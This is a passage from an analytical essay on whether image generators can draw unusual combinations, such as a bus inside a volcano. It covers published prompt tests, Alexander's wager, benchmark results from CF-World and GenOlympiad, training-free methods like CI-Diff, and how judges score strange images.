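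All three counts are of the same pictures. Some were borderline, like a gold airplane with purple wings that was correct only "if one counts the back stabilizers as wings". An uncertainty of two in 17 wouldn't matter for a large change, but it is bigger than some of the reported improvements from one model to the next.

By July 2025, ChatGPT, with a newer image generator, did much better, failing on only four of the 17 prompts. According to the notes in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, it got 11 right on the first attempt, one on the second and one on the third. The four failures were the airplane with eagles' wings, a coffee cup full of holes that still held coffee, a bicycle with orange pedals, and the bicycle with no wheels. It also failed on a new prompt for a bicycle with both pedals visible.

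Under the three-attempt rule, the model gets an explanation of its mistake before it tries again, so a success on the third attempt might come from luck, better wording or the model's use of the feedback. Extra attempts also help less when the model keeps producing almost the same image, as it did in November 2024 with the bridgeless violin. Counting only first-attempt successes avoids these problems, and Davis's records are detailed enough for readers to work out that count.

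Most of Davis's prompts change the parts of a familiar object, so they are a better test of whether a model can override a learned default than of whether it can put a familiar object in an unfamiliar place. The results also show how quickly a conclusion can become outdated. Marcus and Davis had described the progress between 2022 and 2024 as slight and suggested that a fix might need "altogether new approaches to learning language", but eight months later most of their examples worked.

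### The wager on five prompts

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon handle prompts like these:

- in stained glass, a library where a woman has a raven on one shoulder and the raven has a key in its beak
- in oils, a factory where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
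- as a 3D render, an astronaut out in space with a lipstick-wearing fox in their arms
- in pixel art, a farmer who stands inside a cathedral and holds a red basketball

A model would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, some model produced at least one image that was right in every detail for each of three of the five prompts. DALL-E 2 scored zero. It came closest on the farmer prompt, but it put the farmer in front of the cathedral instead of inside it, the same mistake as putting a bus in front of a volcano instead of inside it.

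Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on Imagen's pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball. Google did not allow human figures, so robots replaced the people. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to label data and rate model output, showed the images to ten of its raters. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. The ten split evenly on whether a globe on the llama's rear was a bell on its tail, and none thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. By Surge AI's count, only the cat clearly passed.

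Surge AI also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess what the prompts had been. Nobody mentioned a cathedral, or lipstick on the fox. People who know what a picture is supposed to contain may be too ready to see it, and Alexander knew the prompts and had bet money on the result.

At least one success in ten tries is also a low bar. If the images are independent and the model has the same probability of getting each one right, the chances of reaching it are as follows.

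| Success rate per image | At least one right in 10 | At least one right in 512 | All 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 99% | almost 0% |
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 35% |

A model that succeeds on one try in five will usually pass a test that requires at least one success in ten tries, while a model that succeeds on nine tries in ten will usually fail a test that requires ten out of ten. In January 2024 Surge AI published the counts for DALL-E 3 on the wager's prompts: nine out of ten for the cat, two for the farmer and none for the other three, an overall success rate of 22% across 50 images. The cat and the farmer were equal successes under the wager's rule, although a user who wanted the farmer would usually not have got it on the first try.

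The cut-off at ten images could also decide the result. Google's Parti, another model from 2022, passed two prompts by Alexander's own grading, one short of the three it needed, and got another right on the eleventh image.

In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander reported that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, had drawn all of the wager's five scenes correctly on the first try on June 1, 2025, and that the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, had accepted them. This is much stronger evidence than the wager required, because a model with a 20% success rate on each prompt would get all five right on the first try only about once in 3,000 times. But the model still failed on a harder prompt, for a fox in lipstick holding a basketball and reading a newspaper, with a raven on its shoulder that had a key.

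Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded the wager but denied that it proved mastery, because developers can train a model on any specific published problem. He then tried new prompts on GPT-4o. One asked for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and the model failed four times in a row. Marcus contrasted this with its success on the published prompts, but the new prompt was also far more complicated, so the failure doesn't show that publication made the difference. Another of his prompts was a fairer comparison because it was about as complicated as the wager's. It asked for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it, and GPT-4o got it right.

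### A moving car with nobody at the wheel

More recent generators can still fail on a scene that is easy to describe. In *The Self-Driving Car No AI Could Imagine*, Wittmann (2026) tried to generate a picture of a driving-school car on a road in Kiel, Germany, with an instructor in the passenger seat and nobody in the driver's seat. ChatGPT kept putting somebody at the wheel. Wittmann reworded the prompt, put the key detail in capitals and finally tried prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands or rewords the prompt before it reaches the generator. In April 2026, Wittmann gave the final version to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, once each. All three drew the car and the harbour well but put a person in the driver's seat.

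Gemini and Grok each failed in a single attempt, which is weak evidence of a systematic problem. By the Wilson formula, no successes in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as high as 79%. ChatGPT's repeated failures are stronger evidence, although Wittmann doesn't give the number of attempts.

Wittmann's explanation is that the models must extrapolate, because photographs of self-driving cars are so rare that the scene lies outside what the models have learned. But the scene does not require extrapolation in the strict sense, since nothing in it is larger or more numerous than usual. Moving cars, instructors and empty seats are all familiar, and only their combination is rare. Some photographs of cars without drivers also exist, since robotaxis have operated in American cities for years.

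Wittmann explains that the models then fall back on the most probable pattern, which describes a learned default. Another detail supports this reading. Wittmann easily generated the same car with nobody in it, then added the instructor with photo-editing software. So at least one generator could leave the driver's seat empty. It failed when somebody had to sit in the front but not at the wheel. The default should be strongest in that case, because a lone person in the front of a moving car is nearly always the driver.

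Other explanations are possible. Generators often have trouble with negation, and "empty" works like a negation, though the completely empty car counts against this. A generator may also confuse the two front seats, as it might confuse left and right. The prompt was also long, with precise requests for a licence plate, a roof sign, lettering, a ship and a church tower, any of which could have interfered with the instruction about the seat.

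A few variations would help to separate these possibilities. A tester could ask for a suitcase on the driver's seat, which removes the negation but keeps the scene unusual. Asking for the same instructor in a parked car would show whether the default depends on the car moving. If generators succeeded with the parked car and failed with the moving one, "extrapolation" would be a poor description of the problem.

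In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher describes asking each new generator for a spider without its left front leg. Earlier models kept drawing all eight legs. ChatGPT Images 2.0 left one out, but it was the wrong one. The tendency to draw eight legs had weakened, which exposed a second problem, choosing the correct leg to omit.

### How a famous prompt wears out

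Wittmann plans to try the driving-school prompt again on future models. But anyone who collects web pages for training can now collect the blog post, which contains the full prompt, three wrong pictures and a correct one. If enough people copy a test like this and post their results, the scene will no longer be rare in newer training sets. A later model might then succeed because it has learned that particular picture, without improving on other unusual scenes. The scene could also become less rare because, as Wittmann notes, more self-driving cars on the road will mean more photographs of empty driver's seats.

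Developers could also train for a famous prompt on purpose, for example by commissioning pictures of it. Neither route requires an exact copy. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), a study of text models, warns that reworded versions of test questions are extremely hard to find in training data and may have arisen independently rather than leaked from the test. Similarly, a search for the words "horse riding an astronaut" would miss a painting of that scene captioned "the stallion's revenge".

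Marcus has tried to get around the problem by changing the prompts. In one trial with DALL-E 3, he added a bowl of cherries to the horse and the astronaut, and the model failed on the only attempt. He later replaced the astronaut with a monkey with a tree on top of it. But a new prompt may be harder or easier than the old one. In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, Marcus emphasises that a newer generator did better at labelling an ordinary bicycle than at drawing an extra-tall tandem with a rack and panniers. The web has hundreds of diagrams of ordinary bicycles, but a tandem is also more complicated.

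The most careful attempt to catch this kind of training involves language models that write drawing code, not image generators. The programmer Simon Willison asks every major new language model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle this way, and the test is now so well known that people suspect companies of training for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) answered that they would get caught, because other animals on other vehicles would look noticeably worse. An OpenAI employee had also denied that the company optimised for such drawings.

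Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, carried out that check. Seven models drew every pairing of eight animals with six vehicles three times, making 1,008 drawings, and another language model scored them from 1 to 5. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 pairings. Castillo then estimated whether any company's model did better on that pairing than its other drawings of pelicans and bicycles would predict. This extends the interaction from the two-by-two comparison to a larger grid. The largest boost, 0.35 points for GLM-5.2, was small enough to be chance.

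The result makes blatant training for the pelican unlikely, but the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points, so a modest boost could have gone unnoticed. The method also can't detect training on drawings of animals on vehicles in general, since all 48 pairings would improve together, though that improvement might count as real progress anyway.

Some people suspect that prompts become less useful for testing image generators as they become famous, but this has not been documented. Fame alone doesn't seem to make a prompt easy. "A horse riding an astronaut" had been notorious for three years when Marcus tried it on Google's Imagen 4 in June 2025, and all four images were wrong. One reason may be that people mostly share the failures. If a web page pairs those words with a picture of an astronaut on a horse, a model that trains on it learns the wrong answer. Some people deliberately publish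 mismatched images and descriptions. Willison (2026) applauded a collection of supposed pelicans on bicycles that includes a bear on a snowboard, and admitted that most of the pelicans on Willison's own site would have much the same effect on training.

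## Benchmark results for current image generators

A benchmark tests every model on the same prompts, with the same scoring rule. It can cover hundreds of scenes rather than the wager's five. But the average score still depends on how the benchmark's makers chose the prompts, and some recent collections consist of prompts that earlier models had failed.

Standard prompt sets began to include unlikely combinations in 2022. DrawBench, the 200 prompts that Google published with Imagen, had one category for objects in conflicting roles and another for prompts by Marcus, Davis and Aaronson. PartiPrompts, released with Google's Parti a month later, had more than 1,600 prompts and labelled some of them as tests of imagination. T2I-CompBench followed in 2023 with 6,000 prompts, many of which test whether models put colours, shapes and textures on the right objects. Models have largely mastered some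 of the early tests. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) notes that scores on GenEval, a 2023 test of simple object arrangements, have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90, and a successor, GenEval 2, came out in 2025.

### Altered laws of nature in CF-World

In June 2026, Lei and colleagues released CF-World, a set of 1,092 scenarios that alter laws of nature. They started from laws taught in middle-school physics, chemistry, biology, geography and sociology, and had the language model Gemini-3-Pro write 3,000 candidate scenarios. Five of the researchers reviewed the candidates and kept the roughly 36% that at least two of them approved.

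Each scenario has three versions, called levels. For gravity, a level 1 prompt might describe apples falling from a tree. A level 2 prompt would state that gravity pulls upward and that the apples rise into the sky, and a level 3 prompt would mention only the upward gravity.

A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, acts as the judge. It answers several questions about each image with a number from 0 to 1, and the image's score is the weighted average:

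score = Σ (weight × answer) / Σ weight

Questions about image quality have a total weight of 1 to 3, the question about whether the main subject follows the law has 12 to 16, and questions about whether the rest of the scene fits have a total of 7 to 9. If the weights were 2, 14 and 8, a sharp picture in which the apples fall as usual would score 2/24 = 0.08, so a model can't do well just by making attractive pictures. If the apples hovered instead and earned half credit, but the rest of the scene still failed, the score would be (2 + 7)/24 = 0.38.

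If a model scores below 0.5 on the ordinary version of a scenario, its scores on the two altered versions are set to zero. This avoids giving credit for an altered scene when the model can't draw the ordinary one, but it also lets failures on ordinary scenes lower the scores for altered ones. A model that would have averaged 0.50 at level 2 would average about 0.40 if it failed one ordinary scene in five.

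These are the average scores of five of the 14 models, with Gemini-3-Pro as the judge.

| Model | Level 1: real law | Level 2: altered law, result stated | Level 3: altered law, result not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL (open) | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| BAGEL-CoT (open, reasons in text first) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| FLUX.2-dev (open) | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (closed) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
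| Nano Banana Pro (closed) | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

All 14 models did worse at level 2 than at level 1, and worse again at level 3. From level 1 to level 2, scores fell by 35 points for FLUX.2-dev and 17 points for Google's Nano Banana Pro. The closed models were still well ahead on the altered laws when a second judge, Qwen3-VL, scored them. Both judges' scores matched people's fairly well overall, but less well on some of the altered scenes.

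Lei and colleagues also summarise the drop from level 1 to level 2 as a "Prior Resistance Rate", the level 2 average divided by the square root of the level 1 average. It is 0.53 for FLUX.2-dev and 0.79 for Nano Banana Pro. The ten open models rank in almost the same order by this rate as by the level 2 score alone, so the rate adds little.

Part of the drop may come from the scoring. Lei and colleagues told the Qwen judge to be balanced about ordinary scenes but to look for flaws in altered ones, because in early trials it had given high marks to images that still looked ordinary. The correction was sensible, but it means the levels are scored on slightly different scales.

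Prompts with altered laws also test more than recombination. Lei and colleagues wrote 198 prompts with simple symbolic elements, covering 33 rules, to test whether models can follow a rule at all. The best open model, Z-image, scored 0.61 on real rules and 0.53 on altered ones, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both. Open models therefore often fail to apply even a familiar rule. Their low scores at level 3 are weak evidence of whether they could draw a bus in a volcano, which breaks no law.

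### Rare pairs under ordinary laws

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to unusual scenes. Lei and colleagues took 113 rare pairs of concepts from an older collection, used Gemini-3-Pro to generate a common counterpart for each, and turned both into prompts. The Qwen judge scored the images from ten open models. An image got 1 if both concepts were present and correctly related, 0.5 if the relationship was slightly off or one concept was partly malformed, and 0 if a concept was missing or the two had merged. The instructions were the same for common and rare pairs, so this comparison is fairer than the one between levels.

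| Model | Common pairs | Rare pairs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.99 | 0.90 | 9 points |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.97 | 0.90 | 7 points |
| Z-image | 0.98 | 0.89 | 9 points |
| Qwen-Image | 0.97 | 0.86 | 11 points |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 11 points |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 14 points |
| BAGEL | 0.98 | 0.83 | 15 points |
| Lumina-DiMOO | 0.97 | 0.82 | 15 points |
| OmniGen2 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 15 points |
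| Show-o2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 12 points |

The average drop is 12 points. With the same judge, the same ten models lost an average of 46 points when the prompt altered a law and stated the result. The contrast is large, although subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless because they come from different prompts and scoring rules. Quoting CF-World's main scores as evidence that open models can't combine familiar things in new ways would greatly overstate the problem.

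The drop is still real, since all ten models dropped and the margin of error for a single model's drop is about 7 points at most if each pair counts as one observation. The drop also looks bigger as a ratio of the shortfalls from a perfect score, because the common scores are so close to 1. FLUX.2-dev fell short by 0.01 on common pairs and by 0.10 on rare ones. A score of 0.90 does not mean that 90% of the images were right, since a model would get the same score if 80% were right and the rest got half marks.

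### Where the rare pairs came from

The 113 pairs come from *Lost in Translation*, in which Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) looked for combinations that image generators could not draw. When given their main example, "a tea cup of iced coke", models drew a glass instead of a tea cup, because photographs usually show iced coke in a glass.

The researchers first found 50 pairs that produced wrong images, then had the language model GPT-3.5 suggest more of the same kind. This gave them 499 pairs that models failed to draw when the prompt was just the two names separated by a comma. GPT-3.5 then wrote five full prompts for each pair, models made four images for each prompt, and people checked the results. For 272 pairs, all 20 images were wrong. The researchers used 173 of these pairs for their main experiments and set the others aside as a more ordinary kind of failure.

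Zhao and colleagues chose the pairs because models from 2023 had failed on them. Lei and colleagues don't say whether they drew their 113 pairs from the 173 hardest or from the wider collection, but even the wider collection had gone through the first filter. The common counterparts did not go through this filter. If current models share some weaknesses with those of 2023, the selection makes the gap larger than it would be for rare pairs chosen without looking at any model's output. The twelve-point gap is therefore more likely to overestimate the effect of rarity alone than to underestimate it.

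The selection also shows how much models have improved. When none of 20 images is right, the Wilson formula puts the true success rate at 16% or less. If most of the 113 pairs came from the group with no correct images, open models went from near zero to scores between 0.80 and 0.90 in under three years. People scored the images in one study and a program that gives half marks scored them in the other, but a change that large can hardly be due to scoring alone.

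Only some of the pairs involve a setting. Zhao and colleagues' categories include animals in the wrong habitat and local dishes in foreign places, such as sushi in New York City, which, like a bus in a volcano, put something in an unusual setting. Other categories are drinks in the wrong container and mismatched outfits. Some suggested pairs, like orange juice in a coffee mug, are not particularly rare in daily life, and nobody counted how often the pairs appear in training data. Lei and colleagues give one average for all 113 pairs, so it isn't known whether odd settings are easier or harder than odd containers.

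The experiment also covers only two of the four cells in the two-by-two comparison. If the common counterpart of iced coke in a tea cup is iced coke in a glass, the experiment doesn't test how well the model draws tea cups in general. That is unlikely to matter for tea cups, but it would matter for a setting such as the inside of a volcano.

### Describing a thing without naming it

Lei and colleagues also tested whether the names of things trigger learned defaults. In the level 2 prompts, they replaced the nouns for the target object or attribute with descriptions and left the altered law unchanged. A tester could similarly replace "bus" with "a long vehicle with rows of seats and windows".

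All ten open models scored higher with the descriptions, but most gains were small. FLUX.2-dev gained the most, from 0.42 to 0.51, and Janus-Pro-7B gained 0.01. When the researchers repeated the original test with five different sets of starting noise, level 2 scores typically varied by 0.01 to 0.02, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. The larger gains may have occurred because the name "bus" leads a model to draw a road and a description doesn't. Or descriptions may help because they tell the model more about what to draw. In that case, adding detail while keeping the name should work just as well, but Lei and colleagues did not test this.

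The paper also suggests that diffusion models' defaults are tied to particular words, while those of unified models are deeper and persist when the prompt is reworded. Its results hardly support this. Rewording raised the score of the unified model Show-o2 by 0.06, but those of the diffusion models SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image by only 0.02 each.

### GenOlympiad, a set of prompts chosen for difficulty

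GenOlympiad, released in October 2026, is a set of 801 prompts meant to expose the limits of the best image generators. The prompts are long, with a median of 169 words, and cover nine areas, including large quantities, legible text, physical consistency and 3D reasoning. One prompt describes 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131, and another describes a boat's compass with its needle pointing at the setting sun. The counterfactual area has prompts that contradict common sense, such as one in which a football team celebrates because it got the lowest score.

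Hu and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 5 draft about 1,600 tasks and tried them on five generators. They kept a task if no more than two generators got full marks and the average score was either below 35 out of 100 or below 60 with at least one zero. Because the tasks were selected for low scores, the results show that hard prompts still exist, but not how often a model fails on the prompts people normally write.

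Scoring begins with easy questions, such as whether there are many dice in the picture, and one wrong answer gives the image a zero. For most of the hard questions, software marks the relevant objects in the image, for example with a box around each die, and a program then counts or measures them. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which the image meets every hard requirement, and the relaxed score gives partial credit. If the software can't locate the objects after several tries, the task doesn't count for that model. Weaker models had more tasks excluded this way, which probably inflates their scores.

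| System | All tasks, strict | All tasks, relaxed | Counterfactual, strict | Counterfactual, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 23.0 | 36.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 | 27.8 | 39.3 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 48.9 | 33.0 | 48.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 56.1 | 38.4 | 50.2 |

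FLUX.2 dev scored 0.90 on the rare pairs and 3.5 on this test. Both results can be right because the rare-pair prompts described two things in a simple relationship, while the prompts in this test were long lists of exact requirements that other generators had already failed to meet.

The strongest image models scored somewhat higher on the counterfactual tasks than overall, but this doesn't mean that defying common sense is easy for them. Hu and colleagues applied the same difficulty filter in every area, which would have removed most of any natural difference in difficulty between areas. The area scores are also unstable. When the researchers reran GPT-Image-2.5, its overall strict score fell only from 14.9 to 14.2, but its counterfactual score fell from 23.0 to 18.4.

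The filter also complicates comparisons between models. Hu and colleagues filtered tasks using five generators, including GPT-Image-2 but not its successor, GPT-Image-2.5. The filter removed many tasks that GPT-Image-2 could do, so the difference between its strict score of 10.2 and GPT-Image-2.5's 14.9 may exaggerate the improvement. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may have lowered the scores of the five models they used.

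### What prompt rewriting changes

GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, with the same generator and scoring. Rewriting them with PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller model built for that purpose, barely changed the score, to 15.1, so rewording alone was not enough.

The gain varied widely by area. The strict score rose from 6.5 to 55.8 in the area where the model has to calculate something before it can draw, presumably because GPT-5.6 Sol could do the calculation and state the result, for instance by listing 23 dice that add up to 131. The score for text in images rose from 30.4 to 62.2. In spatial and 3D reasoning, the strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, perhaps because a written description does little to help a model get perspective right. The counterfactual score rose from 23.0 to 33.0.

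For many of these tasks, then, the difficulty was working out what to draw. Results for language models that draw by writing code also suggest this. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5 when it produced the pictures itself as web pages, though they were less attractive than the best image generators' pictures.

A commercial product may rewrite the prompt before generating an image, which makes it harder to say what a benchmark measures. A user types "a bus inside a volcano", but the generator may receive a paragraph about a yellow bus on black rock, lit from below by lava. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*, OpenAI's Images 2.0 has a reasoning stage of this kind. A good picture then shows that the whole system can handle the request. That may be all that matters to a user, but it doesn't show whether the generator could have produced the unusual scene from the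 original prompt.

Lei and colleagues tested BAGEL both with and without written reasoning, which allows a cleaner comparison. Over five runs with the Qwen judge, reasoning raised its average score from 0.30 to 0.44 when the prompt stated the result of the altered law, and from 0.17 to 0.29 when it did not. On the rare pairs, BAGEL scored 0.90 with reasoning and 0.83 without, but this difference could be due to chance because there were only 113 pairs. Some of the gap between closed and open models in CF-World may therefore be due to language processing before drawing starts, not to better drawing.

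If a generator fails on a short prompt but succeeds on a rewritten one, it must have been able to draw the combination and failed because of how it interpreted the short prompt. That would be good evidence of compositional generalisation, even though the generator needed the rewritten prompt. However, the rewriter may change the request. It could turn "a bus inside a volcano" into a bus on the gravel floor of a wide, grassy crater, which is close to an ordinary photograph of the car park in Diamond Head. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each image against the original requirements. Testers of commercial products should do the same, and should save the rewritten prompt if the company reveals it.

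To find out what the generator itself can do, a tester could give an open model a short prompt and a rewritten version for each of two scenes, one common and one rare. If rewriting helps equally with both scenes, it is just making the prompts clearer. If it helps mostly with the rare scene, it is probably counteracting a learned default.

### Drawing rare combinations without retraining

Several groups have developed methods that get existing diffusion models to draw rare combinations without further training. When such a method succeeds without changing the model's parameters, the model must already have had most of what it needed to draw the combination.

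Zhao and colleagues built a method for SDXL, an open model from 2023. To draw iced coke in a tea cup, the method begins denoising with only the tea cup, the concept SDXL tends to leave out, and then switches to the full prompt. A program adjusts when the switch happens until the image matches both concepts about equally well. SDXL alone had drawn none of the 173 hard pairs correctly in 20 images each. With the method, it drew more than half of them correctly at least once. One correct image is a low bar, but it shows that SDXL already had the ability to draw those pairs.

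Rare-to-Frequent, a 2024 method by Dongmin Park and colleagues, uses a common concept to help generate a rare one. According to *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model picks out the unusual attribute in a prompt like "a bearded apple" and finds something that commonly has it, such as a bearded person. The generator then uses both prompts during denoising. Park and colleagues also created RareBench, a set of 320 prompts in eight categories. Five categories cover single objects with an unusual property, shape, texture, action or mixture of these, and three cover several such objects together.

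RareBench mainly tests strange objects, not familiar objects in strange places. To cover settings, Jiang and colleagues added 40 scenes, including a penguin waddling in the desert and a bee building a nest in a space capsule. They used a vision-language model to score the images from 0 to 100. On these scenes, Rare-to-Frequent barely changed Stable Diffusion 3's score, which was 61.5 without it and 61.0 with it. On unusual textures, it raised the score from 62.0 to 76.5. This fits the method's design, because it borrows unusual attributes from other things, and a penguin in a desert has no unusual attribute.

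#### CI-Diff

Jiang and colleagues' own method, CI-Diff (July 2026), tries to isolate what is unusual about a prompt and amplify it. Most diffusion models already make two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerate the difference between them. CI-Diff adds a third prediction for an ordinary version of the prompt:

prediction = s₁ · ε(rare) + (1 − s₁) · ε(empty) + s₂ · [ ε(rare) − ε(common) ]

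Here ε is the predicted noise, "rare" is the full prompt (a hairy octopus), "common" is the ordinary version (an octopus), and "empty" is no prompt. The first two terms are the usual procedure. The last term subtracts the prediction for an octopus from the prediction for a hairy octopus, which leaves roughly the contribution of "hairy", and s₂ sets how strongly to add it. The best value of s₂ on average was 5, and at 9 the octopus lost its shape. To prevent such distortions, CI-Diff also makes the model follow the outline of an ordinary picture of the object for most of the process.

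With CI-Diff, Stable Diffusion 3.5's score rose from 80.0 to 93.0 on unusual properties and from 64.5 to 74.5 on the added scenes. SDXL's score on the scenes rose by only one point. The language model that scored the images had also written the scene prompts, so its scores are not entirely independent. Ten volunteers also preferred the CI-Diff images, rating the scenes 87.5 against 74.0 for the plain model, but they saw only five of the 40 scenes.

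It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing a default. Scores still improved, though less, when Jiang and colleagues subtracted the prediction for an unrelated prompt, such as "a car", or for no prompt, so part of the gain seems to come from stronger guidance in general or from the outline. The rule for making the common prompt also suits settings poorly. It keeps nouns and drops adjectives, which turns "a hairy frog" into "a frog", but it would keep both "penguin" and "desert" because both are nouns.

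#### Replacing the prompt during denoising

Huberman and colleagues (CVPR 2026) use the fact that the early denoising steps fix the layout. Their method changes the prompt partway through denoising, so that no prompt conflicts with the model's defaults at a step where the conflict would affect the image. A language model writes up to three prompts and sets when to switch between them.

To draw a coin floating on water, for example, the generator starts with a leaf floating on water and switches to the coin at step 4 of 50. For a cockatoo swimming in the ocean, it starts with a duck, then switches to a parrot and finally to the cockatoo. The language model finds no good stand-in for a polar bear in a desert, so the generator gets "a desert" for the first two steps and then the full prompt. A bus in a volcano might begin as a large, box-shaped rock on a crater floor.

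The result depends on the choice of stand-in object and on when the generator switches from it to the intended one. If a snowman is added to a desert scene only at step 5, it comes out small because the layout has left little room for it. A pillow fort can stand in for a tent in a bedroom, but if the switch comes too late, only the fine details change. Moving the switch by one or two steps did little harm.

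| Prompt set | FLUX | FLUX with changing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary prompts | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| Whoops! (500 scenes that defy common sense) | 78.9 | 85.1 |
| Whoops-Hard (the 100 hardest of those) | 44.3 | 62.1 |
| ContraBench (40 new contradictory prompts) | 57.2 | 66.2 |

The scores run from 20 to 100, with GPT-4o as the judge. In a separate study, 61 people judged the new method's image a better match for the prompt than plain FLUX's in 81% of comparisons. The method also reduced the drift from photograph to cartoon, producing realistic images of the kangaroo delivering mail whether or not the prompt asked for realism. FLUX could therefore already produce that scene as a photograph but defaulted to a cartoon.

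These prompt sets again mix unusual settings with other kinds of oddity, and there is no separate score for unusual settings. ContraBench includes a cow on a city rooftop and a fireplace inside an igloo, but also a snake with feet. According to the prompt lists in Huberman and colleagues' supplement, Whoops-Hard has prompts for a passenger plane in a parking lot, but also for a square apple and a crab with four claws.

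The examples with stand-ins suggest that FLUX can separate an arrangement from the objects in it. It can take the layout of a leaf on water and finish the picture with a coin, which a model that only stored whole scenes could not do. But the language model supplies the knowledge that a leaf floats and is about the right size, so the success is partly due to its planning.

Huberman and colleagues also attributed 63% of the method's remaining failures to a poor stand-in, 3% to bad timing and 33% to the generator itself. A stand-in chosen by a person fixed many of the failures in the first group, so even the improved method sometimes fails on scenes the generator can produce. The failures attributed to the generator are the most useful for finding its real limits. They include a man jumping into an empty swimming pool and a compass with the wrong letters, which FLUX got wrong even with well-chosen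 prompts.

### The newest systems and a missing comparison

New versions appear faster than benchmarks can cover them. GenOlympiad includes GPT-Image-2.5, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) on September 8. OpenAI released the next version less than two months later, on November 4. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) emphasises faster generation, animated images and more precise editing, which would not necessarily make the model better at rare combinations.

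Popularity rankings are a poor substitute for benchmark scores. On Image Arena, where people choose between two models' pictures, Images 2.0 took first place within 12 hours of its launch, and The Next Web reported a record lead of 242 points over Google's Nano Banana 2. On GenOlympiad, however, Nano Banana 2 is slightly ahead, with a strict score of 12.4 compared with 10.2 for Images 2.0. People who compare pictures may care more about how good they look than about whether every detail is right. Across many models, GenOlympiad scores correlate with arena rankings, but not reliably enough to predict how a given model will handle a given kind of request.

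A bigger gap is that CF-World, GenOlympiad, RareBench and ContraBench don't vary object and setting separately. Whoops! comes closest, because its prompts were written by describing two things that go together and then replacing one with something that doesn't fit. Each strange prompt therefore has an ordinary counterpart, but the two prompts cover only two of the four combinations of object and setting.

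Adding the other combinations of object and setting would take little work. Jiang and colleagues' penguin in the desert needs three more prompts, such as a penguin on ice, a tent in the desert and a tent on ice. Doing this for all 40 scenes would give 160 prompts, few enough to generate many images for each.

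## Whether people and software score strange images correctly

A test that puts every object in every setting can still mislead if the person or program judging whether each image matches its prompt recognises some scenes better than others. Like the generator, the judge has learned mostly from ordinary pictures, so it may fail to recognise a correctly drawn bus because the bus is in a crater.

Suppose a generator correctly draws a bus on a road 90% of the time, and a bus inside a volcano just as often. The judge recognises 95% of the correct road images but only 85% of the correct volcano images, and it never passes an incorrect image. The road scene scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, and the volcano scene scores 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%. The judge's errors account for the entire nine-point drop that the tester would report. Testing a boulder in the volcano for comparison wouldn't reveal the problem,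 because a judge that expects boulders in craters would recognise them easily.

### How each kind of judge works

Human raters usually see an image and its prompt and say whether the two match. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked three people whether each image matched its prompt and whether its objects were well formed. Only the first answer counted. The second question let raters record that a picture was ugly, so that this would not affect their verdict on the match. All three raters agreed on 85.1% of the images, although the prompts were simple and covered only objects, colours, counts and positions.

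CLIP, the model that ranked DALL-E's avocado armchairs, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a caption. Training adjusts both networks so that each image's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The CLIP score of a generated image is the similarity between its numbers and the prompt's. Because the score is a single number, a tester can't tell from a low score whether the bus or the volcano is missing. The training also doesn't force CLIP to distinguish a bus from the street around it, since the street helps to identify the right caption too.

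An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises. The GenEval benchmark uses a detector trained on COCO photographs to check which objects are present and how many there are. It uses CLIP to identify each object's colour after blanking out the background, and it works out positions from the coordinates of the boxes. According to Kamath and colleagues, a correct picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail because the two boxes overlap too much. A bus inside a volcano would have the same problem, and the detector also has no category for volcanoes.

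The fourth kind of judge is a vision-language model that answers questions about the image. There are several ways to turn its answers into a score:

- VQAScore asks whether the image shows the whole prompt and uses the probability that the model gives to "Yes".
- TIFA has a language model split the prompt into several questions and uses the share that the judge answers as expected.
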